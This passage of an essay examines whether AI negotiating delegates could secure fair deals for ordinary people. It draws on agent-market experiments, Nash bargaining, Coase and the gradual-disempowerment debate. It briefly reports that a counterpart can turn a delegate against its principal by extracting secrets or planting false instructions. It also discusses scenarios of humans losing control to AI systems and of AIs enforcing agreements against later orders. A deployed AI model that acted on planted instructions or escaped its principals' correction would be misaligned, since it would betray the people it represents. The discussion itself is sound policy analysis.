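Sellers lost much more than buyers did by using a weak model. One possible reason is that only the seller knew the wholesale cost, so it had more to give away. Zhu and colleagues say a seller using GPT-3.5 earned 14% less, but that figure is the fall in price, and profit would fall by more. If a dealer buys a car for $16,000 and usually sells it for $20,000, a 14% lower price cuts the profit from $4,000 to $1,200.

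GPT-3.5 was already old in 2025, so the gap might have been a temporary effect of comparing old models with new ones. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is better evidence on this point, because it compared two recent models in a market for real goods. The company recruited 69 employees in December 2025 and gave each $100 to spend. Its AI, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Claude agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system, without consulting the people they represented.

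Anthropic ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

Across all four markets, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic assigned the models at random, so differences between the employees are unlikely to explain the gap. But the agents chose which deals to make, so part of Opus's advantage may have come from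 finding better opportunities.

People with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku, though they may have taken some of these deals from the Haiku users. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. The real market, where everyone had Opus, produced 186, slightly fewer than the average of about 199 in the three test markets. These totals don't suggest that giving everyone the better model increased the number of deals.

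The employees didn't seem to notice which model they had. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference for the better model. But Anthropic had shown these people the results of all four markets. Someone with one AI and one result has nothing to compare it with, and would find a bad deal even harder to spot.

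Experiments have found different effects from the instructions people give their agents, so it is unclear whether better instructions could make up for a weaker model. In *Project Deal*, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the prices it got, once Anthropic had accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers chose. Instructions made a big difference in the tournament by Vaccaro and colleagues, where every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and only the instructions differed. Friendly agents reached more deals and earned more in the lease and job negotiations, where each side could give way on what mattered less to it, but tougher agents got more out of the deals they did reach.

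The two findings may be compatible. The tournament's competitors could test and revise their instructions, and the best of them wrote detailed plans, while the employees had a short chat with Claude. People who are good at instructing AIs might therefore close some of the gap, but everyone else would be left where they were. We can't tell from the tournament how much friendliness itself contributed, because the competitors chose their own styles, and those who wrote friendly instructions may also have written instructions that were better in other ways.

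In *Project Deal*, the company that makes the models ran a friendly market among volunteer coworkers. Many enjoyed it, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. A market where strangers and companies try to exploit each other's agents would be a much harder test.

### From chairs to treaties

The argument about loyal AIs depends on AI delegates finding the gains available to the people they represent. The experiments support this when two parties haggle over a price, and in a market where someone has already narrowed the choice to a few good options. They give much less support when a dozen agents have to arrange a chain of swaps or when one agent has to compare a hundred offers. These weaknesses may be temporary. The newest model in these experiments, Opus 4.5, is no longer Anthropic's best, and developers can probably correct an elementary mistake like accepting the first offer.

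The evidence on loyalty under pressure is harder to interpret. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses in their market to the agents' mistakes, not to agents pursuing different interests. None of these experiments looked for delegates secretly pursuing their own goals. They show that the other side can get a delegate to act against its principal's interests by asking it for a secret or planting a false instruction, and that some models resist this much better than others.

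The results also show that it matters whose model is stronger. This is a bigger problem for Greenblatt, who wants AI representatives to protect each person's share of wealth and power, than for someone who claims only that bargaining makes everybody better off. A Haiku user who paid $2.45 too much for a lamp may still have preferred the lamp to the money. But small losses add up over thousands of deals, and losses could be much larger when a citizen's AI faces a company's. Giving everyone better models would remove the crudest errors but might not close the gap between stronger and weaker models. When Zhu and colleagues tested Qwen models of six sizes, the larger ones got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

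Agreeing on the price of a chair is also far easier than agreeing on a treaty or paying for a public good, which benefits people whether or not they helped to pay for it. A buyer has to pay to get the chair, but a country that refuses to cut its emissions still benefits when other countries cut theirs, so its loyal delegate has a reason to stay out of the deal. None of these experiments let an agent benefit from a deal it had stayed out of. Nor did they test whether agents could catch each other cheating after a deal, which is the main difficulty for Ash and Birch.

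Treaties would also bring back some of the problems of barter. One government may want inspections, another computer chips and a third a promise of military protection, with no common currency to compare these. Their delegates would also need to understand much more complicated preferences. *The Coasean Singularity?* points out that it is easier to delegate selling a house than buying one, because a seller mostly cares about the price and the speed of the sale, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. An agent can miss something obvious even in a simple purchase. In *Project Deal*, Claude correctly worked out what kind of snowboard one employee would like, but bought him the exact model he already owned.

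## Would the agreements be fair, or would they confirm existing power?

In the experiments, people with weaker models got worse prices. Giving everyone an equally good model might fix that, but some people would still have more money, stronger legal rights or a better fallback if the talks failed. To see what difference these advantages make, suppose that every delegate is equally skilled and completely loyal.

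### Dividing 100

Two parties can share 100, but only if they agree how to divide it. The standard rule for such cases comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which lists conditions that a reasonable division should meet. The division should leave no gain unclaimed and treat parties in identical positions identically. It shouldn't depend on the units used to measure a party's satisfaction, or on options the parties would have passed over anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. The parties should choose the agreement that maximizes the product of their gains, where a party's gain is how much better it does than it would without a deal.

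Call their disagreement points d1 and d2, and let x be party 1's share of the 100. Party 1 then gains x − d1 and party 2 gains 100 − x − d2. These gains always add up to the same total, 100 − d1 − d2, and two numbers with a fixed total have the largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

x = (100 + d1 − d2) / 2

If both parties would get nothing without a deal, each gets 50. If party 1 could get 60 on its own and party 2 nothing, party 1 ends up with 80 and party 2 with 20. Each gains 20 from the deal, so party 1 remains 60 ahead.

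Better negotiation doesn't change this. If party 2's old delegate was so clumsy that the talks usually collapsed, a superb one helps by securing the 20. But party 1's delegate is just as good, and party 1 can still walk away with 60. Party 2 would do better with another offer to fall back on. If it could get 20 elsewhere, the same formula would give it 30.

Real negotiators don't have to follow Nash's rule, but there are reasons to expect AIs to follow something like it. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein reached the same even split of the gain with a different model, in which two players take turns making offers (Rasmusen 2020, *Back to Bargaining Basics*). Some AI researchers also treat Nash's rule as a goal. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) lists it among the core requirements for a trustworthy AI negotiator, along with a guarantee that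 nobody does worse than they would without a deal. According to the paper, AIs trained on records of human bargaining reproduce the power imbalances in those records. An AI that met the paper's standard perfectly would avoid that fault, but it would still divide the 100 into 80 and 20.

The even split of the gain also depends on both sides being equally able to take risks. Krier's poor farmer, who needs the rich factory's cash, is less able to take them. Suppose the two can share £100 if they agree and get nothing if they don't. The factory values every pound equally, but the farmer values the first pounds most, so £100 is worth only twice as much to him as £25. Nash's rule then gives him £33 and the factory £67, because he has more to lose if the talks fail. Rasmusen's model also gives the more cautious player less. Urgency has a similar effect. The lecture notes *Behavioural Economics*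 explain that when players take turns making offers, their shares depend entirely on how much each loses from delay. A loyal delegate can keep the farmer's need for cash secret, but that helps only until the factory's delegate guesses it from his address or his debts.

### Two movements in a race

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, works through a case with much higher stakes. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if most habitats disappear. The two sides are racing to build the first AI capable enough to give its owner control of the future. Each side values winning at 100 and losing at 0 on its own scale.

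With even odds, each side can expect 50 from the race. But the ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The two sides could agree to remove the animals that the ecologists would miss least and keep some of everything, and Tomasik guesses that each side might value this at about 60. He then considers a race that the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. He assumes that if the welfarists' score is A, the ecologists can get at most 100 − A²/100. Applying Nash's rule to this formula gives the following results:

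| Ecologists' chance of winning | Expected from the race (ecologists, welfarists) | Score under the deal (ecologists, welfarists) | Gain from the deal (ecologists, welfarists) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50, 50 | 63, 61 | 13, 11 |
| 80% | 80, 20 | 89, 33 | 9, 13 |

(Tomasik's own figures for the second case are 88 and 34, because he read them off a table that goes up in steps of two.) In the unequal race, the weaker movement gains more from the deal than the stronger one, at least when each movement's gain is measured on its own scale. But the weaker movement still gets only a third of what it wanted, while the stronger one gets almost nine tenths.

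A different bargaining rule wouldn't help much. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique answer. Under their rule, each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. In the unequal race, switching to this rule changes both scores by about 0.2 or less, while changing the odds from 80–20 to even would give the welfarists another 27 points. If both rules start from what each side could get without a deal, that starting point can matter far more than the choice of rule, which Torges worried AIs might fight over.

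Tomasik accepts this conclusion but doesn't like it. He writes that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power", even though most people feel that everyone deserves an equal say.

### Who has to pay whom

In these examples, the advantage came from what a party could get on its own. The law can create the same kind of advantage by giving one side a right that the other has to buy. Suppose a factory earns 60 by emitting fumes, and the people nearby would need 100 to make up for the harm.

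If the residents have a right to clean air, the factory would have to pay them at least 100 for permission to emit. Emitting is worth only 60 to the factory, so it doesn't emit and nobody pays anything. If the factory has a right to emit, the residents have to pay it to stop. It will accept anything above 60, and they will pay anything below 100 if they can afford to. Nash's rule splits the difference, so they pay 80.

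| Who holds the right | Does the factory emit? | Factory | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory, and the residents can afford to pay | No | +80 | −80 | 0 |
| Factory, and the residents can raise only 50 | Yes | +60 | −100 | −40 |

The first two rows illustrate the Coase theorem. The air is clean under either law, but the right is worth 80 to whoever holds it. In the last row, the factory turns down the residents' offer of 50 because emitting earns it 60. The fumes then do more harm than good, even though both delegates are perfect and the talks cost nothing.

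The residents might be able to borrow the rest. If the fumes cost them 100 in lost wages, a lender could advance the money and they could repay it from the wages they no longer lose. But if the harm is breathlessness and broken sleep, clean air won't bring in any money to repay the loan.

An economist who measures harm by what people can and will pay to avoid it would put the harm at 50 and call the pollution efficient. If the same residents held the right, they would refuse any offer below 100, and clean air would be the efficient outcome. Krier concedes that outcomes depend on the initial rights even when bargaining is easy, because wealth affects what people are willing to pay.

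### What would make a deal fair?

The least demanding standard of fairness is that a deal should leave nobody worse off than they would be without it. Bargaining can meet this standard by itself if everyone affected takes part, understands the terms and is free to refuse, because a loyal delegate won't accept less than its principal's fallback. The residents who pay 80 to avoid 100 of harm, for example, end up better off. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) showed that Nash's rule still follows if this standard replaces his condition that no gain goes unclaimed. But someone without a delegate has no disagreement point, so nobody in the negotiation checks whether the deal leaves that person worse off.

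Equal shares of the gain are harder to achieve. Equally good delegates should come close when they divide money between people who are equally able to wait and take risks. The split will be unequal when one side is poor or desperate, as the farmer is. When the parties care about things other than money, it is also unclear what an equal share would be, because nobody knows how to compare ten points on an ecologist's scale with ten on a welfarist's.

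The most demanding standard is that people should have fair rights before they bargain. In the Americas, some enslaved people bought their freedom from the people who enslaved them. Both sides preferred the sale to no sale, and a skilled negotiator might even have split the gain equally. The sale was still unjust, because no one should have had to pay for their own freedom.

Bargaining can't meet this standard by itself, because every bargain starts from some set of rights. People could bargain over the rights themselves, but the old ones would stay in force until they agreed on new ones. Whoever benefits from the old rights would have the better fallback, as party 1 did with its 60.

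### Constitutions and votes

Krier agrees that delegates can't settle who should start with which rights. He calls this "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". He thinks societies should begin with the rights that courts have developed over centuries and change them through democratic politics. He admits that political systems are slow and that special interests have captured parts of them, but he expects AI to improve them. For example, citizens' delegates could discuss policy on their behalf continuously instead of leaving decisions to an election every few years.

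This is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves the fairness of starting rights to politics, where wealth also has influence. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI is arriving amid extreme inequality in wealth and political power, which will make its harms worse. People who benefit from the present rights can spend some of their gains defending them. Krier also suggests that basic property rights might stay fixed while rules on noise and parking could be renegotiated. He has a good reason, since people won't invest if they might lose their property at any moment. But property rights largely determine who is rich, so the rules that are easiest to change would be the ones that matter least to the poor.

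Equal votes would do more, because they give people power that doesn't depend on money. If the neighbourhood votes on the factory's fumes, residents who could raise only 50 can still win because they outnumber the owners. This is a good answer for a local dispute, and it could also be one for national rules on pollution.

However, votes don't measure how much people care. If a factory would give 60 people 1 unit of benefit each and cause 40 people 10 units of harm each, a majority will approve it even though it does 340 units more harm than good. Krier also worries about the opposite problem, that AI could make coordination so easy that minorities can hold majorities hostage. He leaves both problems to whoever designs the voting systems.

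Better contracts could also make it easier to buy votes. A secret ballot discourages this because the buyer can't check how the seller voted. If a delegate could prove what it had done, as ARIA hopes, the seller could show the buyer that proof. A poor voter might then sell a vote cheaply for the same reason the farmer sells his pollution rights cheaply. To keep voting power equal, governments would need to keep such proofs out of elections.

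### A delegate for everyone

Krier also wants governments or charities to provide a basic delegate for anyone who can't afford one, much as public defenders represent people who can't afford a lawyer. Governments could run the service or give people vouchers, as Sweden does for schools. He would put the most funding into help with political decisions, healthcare and education, and none into arguments about parking. Alternatively, everyone could get a basic allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so officials wouldn't have to decide what counts as essential. Krier expects the cost to fall towards zero, and points out that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's.

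That comparison works for things that people use one at a time. A billionaire has no use for 10,000 phones, but could put 10,000 AI agents to work. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether people can get an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. They argue that having many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool. Extra agents don't always help, because similar ones soon duplicate each other's work. Still, giving everyone a free basic agent would guarantee access, but not equal quality or numbers.

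Sharp and colleagues still find the idea promising. They discuss "universal basic agency", under which justice would require every citizen to have access to an agent good enough to be effective, even if others have better ones or more of them. They leave open how good the agent would have to be, and whether governments should provide agents or subsidise private ones. If a government relied on a single provider, people might come to depend on it and competition could suffer.

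Free delegates would also need access to the places where people make deals. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that if someone is entitled to use a website, the site shouldn't block an agent acting for that person unless there is a concrete risk, such as fraud. Otherwise a large shopping site could block its customers' delegates and push those customers towards its own.

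Even if all of this works and everyone gets an equally good delegate, a party with no fallback still ends up with 20 out of 100 when it bargains with a party that can get 60 on its own. Public funding can protect that 20, which is worth doing, but raising it requires changing the parties' fallbacks.

Equal spending power would bring the agreements closer to being fair. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a special currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power and data. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction, each with the same number of clamshells to spend. He considered the result fair if nobody preferred someone else's purchases and unspent clamshells to their own. An auction with equal budgets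 can pass this test because anyone who preferred another person's purchases could have bid for them.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid more cleverly, and that the auction leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. The auction also equalises only what people put up for auction. Residents with equal credits for computing power would still have to pay the factory for clean air if it owned the right to emit. And if people could exchange their credits for ordinary money, those short of cash would sell first.

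### Ten thousand residents

Krier's last answer is that delegates could quickly unite people who are weak on their own. He imagines the delegates of 10,000 residents joining forces in a nanosecond and naming a collective price for accepting a factory's emissions. This would remove much of the effort and expense of organising, which often keep large groups of poor people from acting.

The law still determines whether the factory has to pay the residents' price. Suppose the fumes do $100 of harm to each of 10,000 residents, or $1 million in total, and polluting earns the factory $600,000. If the residents have a legal right to clean air, their coalition can refuse permission or demand full compensation. If the factory has a legal right to pollute, the coalition has to pay it to stop, which would take at least $60 from each resident. If they can afford only $50 each, the fumes continue.

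The factory owner's alternatives also matter. Krier says a multinational polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, an area of expensive holiday homes near New York, even if it does more harm in the favela. If the residents of one favela demand $1 million, the company can go to another. It would lose that option if the two favelas bargained together, and AI could make that much easier to organise. In Nash's formula, if the stronger party could get only 20 elsewhere instead of 60, the weaker party's share would double from 20 to 40.

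This is the best of Krier's answers, because it can improve the terms of a deal without new laws. But factories can form coalitions too. If five employers in a town agree on a maximum wage, their workers can no longer go to a competitor for higher pay. Easier coordination helps the poor more than the rich only to the extent that the rich were already organised, or that the law stops them from organising further.

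### When an unequal deal is better than a fight

Someone who objects to unequal deals still has to consider what would happen without them. In Tomasik's unequal race, the animal welfarists have a four in five chance of getting nothing, while the compromise guarantees them 33. If they reject it because it reflects the ecologists' power, the ecologists will be just as powerful in the race. If the race turned into a war, the losses from fighting would make even a poor deal more attractive.

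Confirming existing power could also protect people from someone who wants to take all of it. If a company or government could use AI to seize control of a country, the citizens would do much better under an agreement that left the would-be ruler rich but let them keep their votes and savings. Greenblatt wants AI representatives to defend roughly that. The present distribution of power is unfair in many ways, but billions of people have a share in it and so have much to lose.

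Some parties may prefer to fight anyway. Tomasik gives the example of someone who values twice the resources four times as much. To that person, an even chance of getting everything is worth twice as much as a guaranteed half. He thinks such people are rare, and the argument for compromise works for everyone else as long as they can trust the other side to keep its word.

Even then, the comparison with war gives people a reason to accept an unequal deal, but doesn't make the deal fair. The comparison is also much weaker for a factory and its neighbours than for rival states. Nobody is likely to start a war over fumes, and a new law could give the neighbours clean air without making them pay for it.

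How long the deal lasts also matters. When countries abolished slavery and extended the vote to women, they took away rights and privileges that powerful people had held for generations. An AI that enforces an agreement even against later orders could prevent similar reforms. The weaker side might ask for a treaty that expires after twenty years, to have peace now and try for better terms later. But the stronger side would probably want something in return, and it might refuse if it could do well enough without a treaty.

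## Could ordinary people's AIs hold their own against those of companies and states?

A citizen would bargain from a weaker position than a company even if their AI delegates were equally good. In practice, the company's delegate would probably be better, and the citizen's position may get worse every year as AI takes over work that companies and governments now need people to do.

### What people have had to offer

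In their paper on gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues warn that institutions may stop serving people they no longer need. Today, companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxes, as well as soldiers and officials who will carry out orders, so they can't ignore what people will put up with. But AI could do the work, and AI companies could pay most of the taxes. The paper concludes that making each AI do what its designers intend won't be enough to keep people from losing influence, and that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing that loss.

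A worker's pay can fall sharply even if her AI delegate negotiates perfectly. Suppose a woman's work is worth 100 a week to her company. Without her, the company could gain 40 by hiring someone else, and she could earn 20 elsewhere. Working together therefore gains them an extra 40, and if they split that equally, she gets 40 in total and the company keeps 60. Now suppose an AI can do her job for 5 a week, and other employers have the same AI. The company can get 95 without her, and she can get nothing elsewhere. Hiring her saves the company only 5, and an equal split of that gives her 2.50.

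Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), think that new institutions alone "won't be stable", because powerful people would already have an incentive to break the social contract before those institutions were finished. So they want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful for as long as possible.

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt doubts that trying to make people more productive with AI would delay their replacement by much. Companies already have huge incentives to do this, he writes, and pushing harder might also speed up the AI that replaces people. He would rather people had loyal AIs and used the power they already hold.

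### When the company has a delegate too

Kulveit answers him in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. He imagines a world where individuals have 60% of the influence, companies 20% and states 20% (illustrative numbers), and every individual then gets a loyal AI. If companies and states don't get them too, someone has to explain why AI developers and the US government would hand out such powerful tools and keep none for themselves. If they do, their AIs will probably be more capable, because they can pay for more computation.

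A big company can already afford better lawyers than a private person can, and Kulveit thinks AI would make this inequality worse. Today the lawyers on both sides are human, and a company's reasoning is often no better than that of its cleverest employee, so one person can sometimes outwit it. A company that can buy better reasoning from AI no longer has that limit.

Suppose a company spends a hundred times as much on a lawsuit as its opponent, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the quality of its case. If the extra money makes the company's case only twice as good as its opponent's, because even the best human lawyers have limited abilities, the company wins two times out of three. If the same money spent on computation makes its case ten times as good, it wins ten times out of eleven.

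Nobody knows which of these is more realistic. Kulveit admits there is no theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the agreements people can reach. His research group tried to study this by having various AIs bargain and look for compromises, but had to stop almost all the work for lack of funding. The experiments in which people with weaker models got worse prices suggest that the effect is real but modest for small purchases, but a lawsuit or a fight over a new law gives the stronger side many more ways to use its advantage.

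The weaker side does have one advantage, which is that work can be quicker to check than to produce. A commenter on Greenblatt's post, discussing how people could supervise AIs, pointed out that a program that takes ten hours to write may take only one to check. A citizen's cheap AI might likewise spot a bad clause in a contract it couldn't have drafted, and she could refuse to sign. This protects her from bad deals as long as she can manage without a deal. It helps much less in a lawsuit or a political campaign, where she can't walk away.

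Kulveit also thinks that companies would win even if their AIs were no better than anyone else's, because they would cooperate more easily. A thousand AIs working for one company can share aims and information, while a thousand citizens' AIs work for people who want different things. Companies also have more to gain from AI. A human brain is well suited to running one person, but a company must divide its thinking among many employees and loses time and information whenever they have to explain things to each other. AI could remove most of that loss.

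One reply is that citizens find it much harder to organise than companies and states do, so making it easier should help them more. Some political economists attribute the power of elites to transaction costs. A small group of well-connected people can easily bargain among themselves and get the policies that suit them, often at the expense of everyone who can't take part. If a million tenants could organise as easily as ten landlords, the landlords would lose that advantage. One reader of Kulveit's post also expected individuals' AIs to coordinate much better than human negotiators do, provided they shared the same values.

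The million tenants all want lower rents, but they may disagree about whether to accept higher taxes or taller buildings in return. A landlord's AI could offer some of them a better deal to leave the coalition. I therefore expect citizens' AIs to do best on single issues where the citizens mostly agree, and worse on a package of laws that affects everyone differently.

Kulveit thinks AI representatives would help "at the margin", but that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens. Another reader proposed that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI and have these AIs debate under fixed rules, like a parliament as large as the population. The reader would ban private competition between AIs because it favours people who start out rich and people reckless enough to let their AIs run unsupervised. The proposal would remove differences in computing power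 among citizens, but it would require a government willing to hold companies to the ban and not use stronger AIs itself.

### Someone with nothing to trade

A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised a more basic difficulty. A manual worker who can't compete with robots could have a loyal AI and still lack "any resources to bargain with". The commenter asked sarcastically whether the AI was supposed to organise a march to seize the data centres.

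This person is worse off than the poor farmer who sells his pollution rights too cheaply, because the factory's owners at least want what the farmer has. A negotiator can get a good price for something the other side needs, or for not doing something the other side fears, but someone who can offer neither can only ask for charity, even with a brilliant negotiator.

The same commenter argued that while AIs are still fairly weak, results depend on the user's skill and attention, so a busy person with no expertise will lose to corporate lawyers and government departments that work on the problem full time. Once AIs were so good that the user's skill no longer mattered, they would also be good enough to have replaced that person at work. The commenter also expected the powerful to take over any public scheme to provide loyal AIs. For example, a government could insist that every AI obey the law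 before its user, which sounds reasonable, and then rewrite the law. Krier's AI advocates would obey the law first, so this objection applies directly to his version of the argument.

But people fall into the trap only if they lose their power as soon as AI can do their jobs, and some kinds of power don't depend on having a job. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians compete hard for their votes. People also own homes and savings, and they can go to court. So there could be a period when AI is good enough to help anyone and people still have something worth defending. Greenblatt's proposals are meant for this period, though he concedes it's unclear whether good AI advisers would arrive before much of the damage was done.

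Someone else replied that the powerful aren't a single group. Even a president with rich allies in the technology industry needs support from factions inside and outside the party to pass a law. If several groups have strong AIs, some will try to corrupt a public scheme and others will try to protect it. If that's right, the manual worker also has a vote to trade. As long as rival groups settle their disputes through elections, each needs votes, and a person with no job has as many votes as anyone else.

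### A ruler who can't be bought out

A vote matters only if the people in office accept the result. This is an example of a problem Krier takes from Acemoglu, that rulers can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Acemoglu examined it in a 2003 paper on what he called the political Coase theorem, which extends Coase's reasoning to politics and holds that if bargaining is costless, people will agree on efficient policies no matter who is in power. Citizens could, for example, pay a ruler to change policies that make the country poor, and would still come out ahead. Acemoglu argued that such deals generally fail because neither side can rely on the other's promises.

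Suppose a country produces 100 a year, and its ruler takes 40 and leaves the citizens 60. If the citizens built new businesses, the country would produce 150. They could then give the ruler 60 and keep 90, so everyone would gain. But once the businesses exist, a ruler who has promised to take only 60 can take 120. The citizens know this, so they don't build them. They could instead offer the ruler a pension of 60 a year to give up power first. But they could then stop paying, and the ruler knows this too. A court could enforce either deal between two companies, but here whoever holds power also controls the court. Perfect AI delegates would find both deals immediately and correctly advise the people they serve to refuse them.

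Automation makes the ruler's promise even less reliable. A ruler who takes 120 today will have less to take later, because people stop building businesses. If AIs run the businesses, production may continue anyway.

*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test of the idea. Players reached better results for the group when the rules gave them more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could commit, and even when players had to redistribute political power before they could use the commitments. The result supports Acemoglu's diagnosis and is encouraging for anyone who hopes that AI will make promises more reliable. But the rules of a laboratory game enforce commitments, whereas a real ruler may be able to change the rules.

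Krier's public prices and automated audits would deter this ruler only if exposure led to a loss of more than 60, the gain from taking 120 instead of 60. The ruler could lose that much if angry citizens voted the ruler out, investors left the country or officials refused to cooperate. Auditing is therefore a good answer in a working democracy, where people often fail to punish abuses because they don't hear about them, but a poor one when everyone knows about the abuse and nobody can do anything about it.

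AI could weaken those punishments while it improves the audits. GideonF (2025) points out in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* that a dictatorship could last indefinitely once it no longer had to worry about mutinies, protests or strikes. AIs in the army and police could refuse illegal orders, which would restrain a ruler more than publicity would. But a ruler who controls the legislature could pass laws that protect the regime, and law-abiding AIs would then enforce them. Such AIs therefore help citizens who already have some control over the laws, but could make things worse for those who don't.

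### Does AI move control to the centre?

Krier prefers bargaining to regulation, relying on Hayek's argument that officials lack local knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it could give central decision-makers that knowledge.

Their model compares two ways of organising a business, such as a chain of two cafés with a headquarters. If each manager owns her café, she has a strong reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes to eat, since she can profit from it even if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, but the managers have less reason to make an effort. Let λ be the number of times more valuable an extra bit of effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Let α be the fraction of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination,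 that a manager could get on her own. Central ownership is then sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value on her own, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

This holds only if headquarters can obtain the managers' local knowledge. In Hayek's case, where the knowledge stays in their heads, central ownership brings no gain from coordination, and the managers should own the cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI can turn much of this knowledge into data that headquarters can own and copy. Walmart's head office, for instance, can now use sales records to learn things that only a local shopkeeper used to know.

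AI also lets headquarters handle more information. With N cafés, of which headquarters can keep track of K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could again get a fifth of the value alone, this gives the following thresholds:

| Cafés that headquarters can keep track of | Central ownership is sure to win if coordination multiplies the value of effort by more than |
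|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

Central ownership can also win below these thresholds, so the thresholds understate the case for it. But the model assumes that managers can make deals with headquarters and never with each other, which is what AI delegates are supposed to help them do. With good delegates, the managers might coordinate their menus and suppliers while keeping their own cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig explain that a centre is useful because a hundred managers need only 100 links to a headquarters, but 9,900 if each has to message every other. Cheap AI negotiators would make those links much less of a burden. So would a shared exchange like the one that rescued the barter experiment, though whoever ran it would gain some of the power of a headquarters.

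Delegates could also make centralisation easier. To represent the doctor who lives next to the confectioner, an AI has to record when the noise bothers her and how much she would pay to stop it. Hayek thought no central authority could collect this kind of knowledge. But if the company that supplies her delegate can read the records, or the government can demand them, the delegate has collected it for them. Delegates could therefore disperse control or concentrate it, depending on who can see the data. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could also carry knowledge outwards from headquarters, and that machines may always struggle to learn very individual preferences, but they expect such exceptions to cover less and less of the economy.

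The paper finds early evidence of centralisation in American shops. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers chose what each store would stock. The four largest firms' share of US retail sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter by 2017. Other studies find that firms that invest heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

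Most of this happened before modern AI, and large chains also grew for other reasons, such as cheaper imports. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do. The evidence makes it more likely that AI will concentrate economic control, but we can't tell from it how far this will go or whether delegates could slow it down. Laws could also keep control dispersed even where centralisation is more efficient, for example by blocking mergers or letting people take their data to a competitor. Large firms would then have a reason to lobby against those laws, and more money to do it with than anyone else.

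### A few people in charge, or nobody

Tom Davidson, who studies how people could use AI to seize power, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that these pressures could leave a small number of owners, executives and officials in control. He doubts that the same pressures would disempower those people too, unless the AIs were misaligned. Even if he's right, a few hundred people with loyal AIs could bargain successfully with each other while the rest of humanity had no say.

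A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper replied to Davidson by asking whom a government's AIs would be loyal to. If they serve the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. If they serve the government as an institution, its human leaders may end up approving whatever the AIs put in front of them, much as British officials collect taxes in the name of a king who has little say over them. Another participant objected that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I was beheaded after fighting Parliament, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. Davidson also asked why the leaders wouldn't see the problem and change the AIs' instructions. Christiano's definition of loyalty leaves a gap here. Under it, an AI should do what its principal wants, but a government contains many people who want different things, and someone has to decide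 whose wishes count.

GideonF describes eight ways in which people could permanently lose control even if their AIs broadly did what they wanted and shut down when told to. In one of them, companies whose owners ever overrule their AIs fall behind companies whose owners never do. Like the boards in Critch's story, the owners keep the right to intervene but can't use it without losing ground to competitors. They would all gain from agreeing to intervene together, but each would rather let the others do it first and take their customers. GideonF doesn't say how likely any of this is. One commenter questioned how much control people have to lose, since a majority of voters in a democracy can't reliably get a particular data centre switched off now. Another answered that Congress could probably pass a law to do it if a large majority of voters cared enough.

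The most reassuring argument is that looking after everyone would cost very little. If output per person grew a hundredfold, sharing half of one percent of total output equally would give everyone half of today's average income. Critch and Christiano agreed in 2021 that supporting humans would eventually take few resources. Davidson adds that people with decent savings could live indefinitely on a small part of the returns from their AIs' investments.

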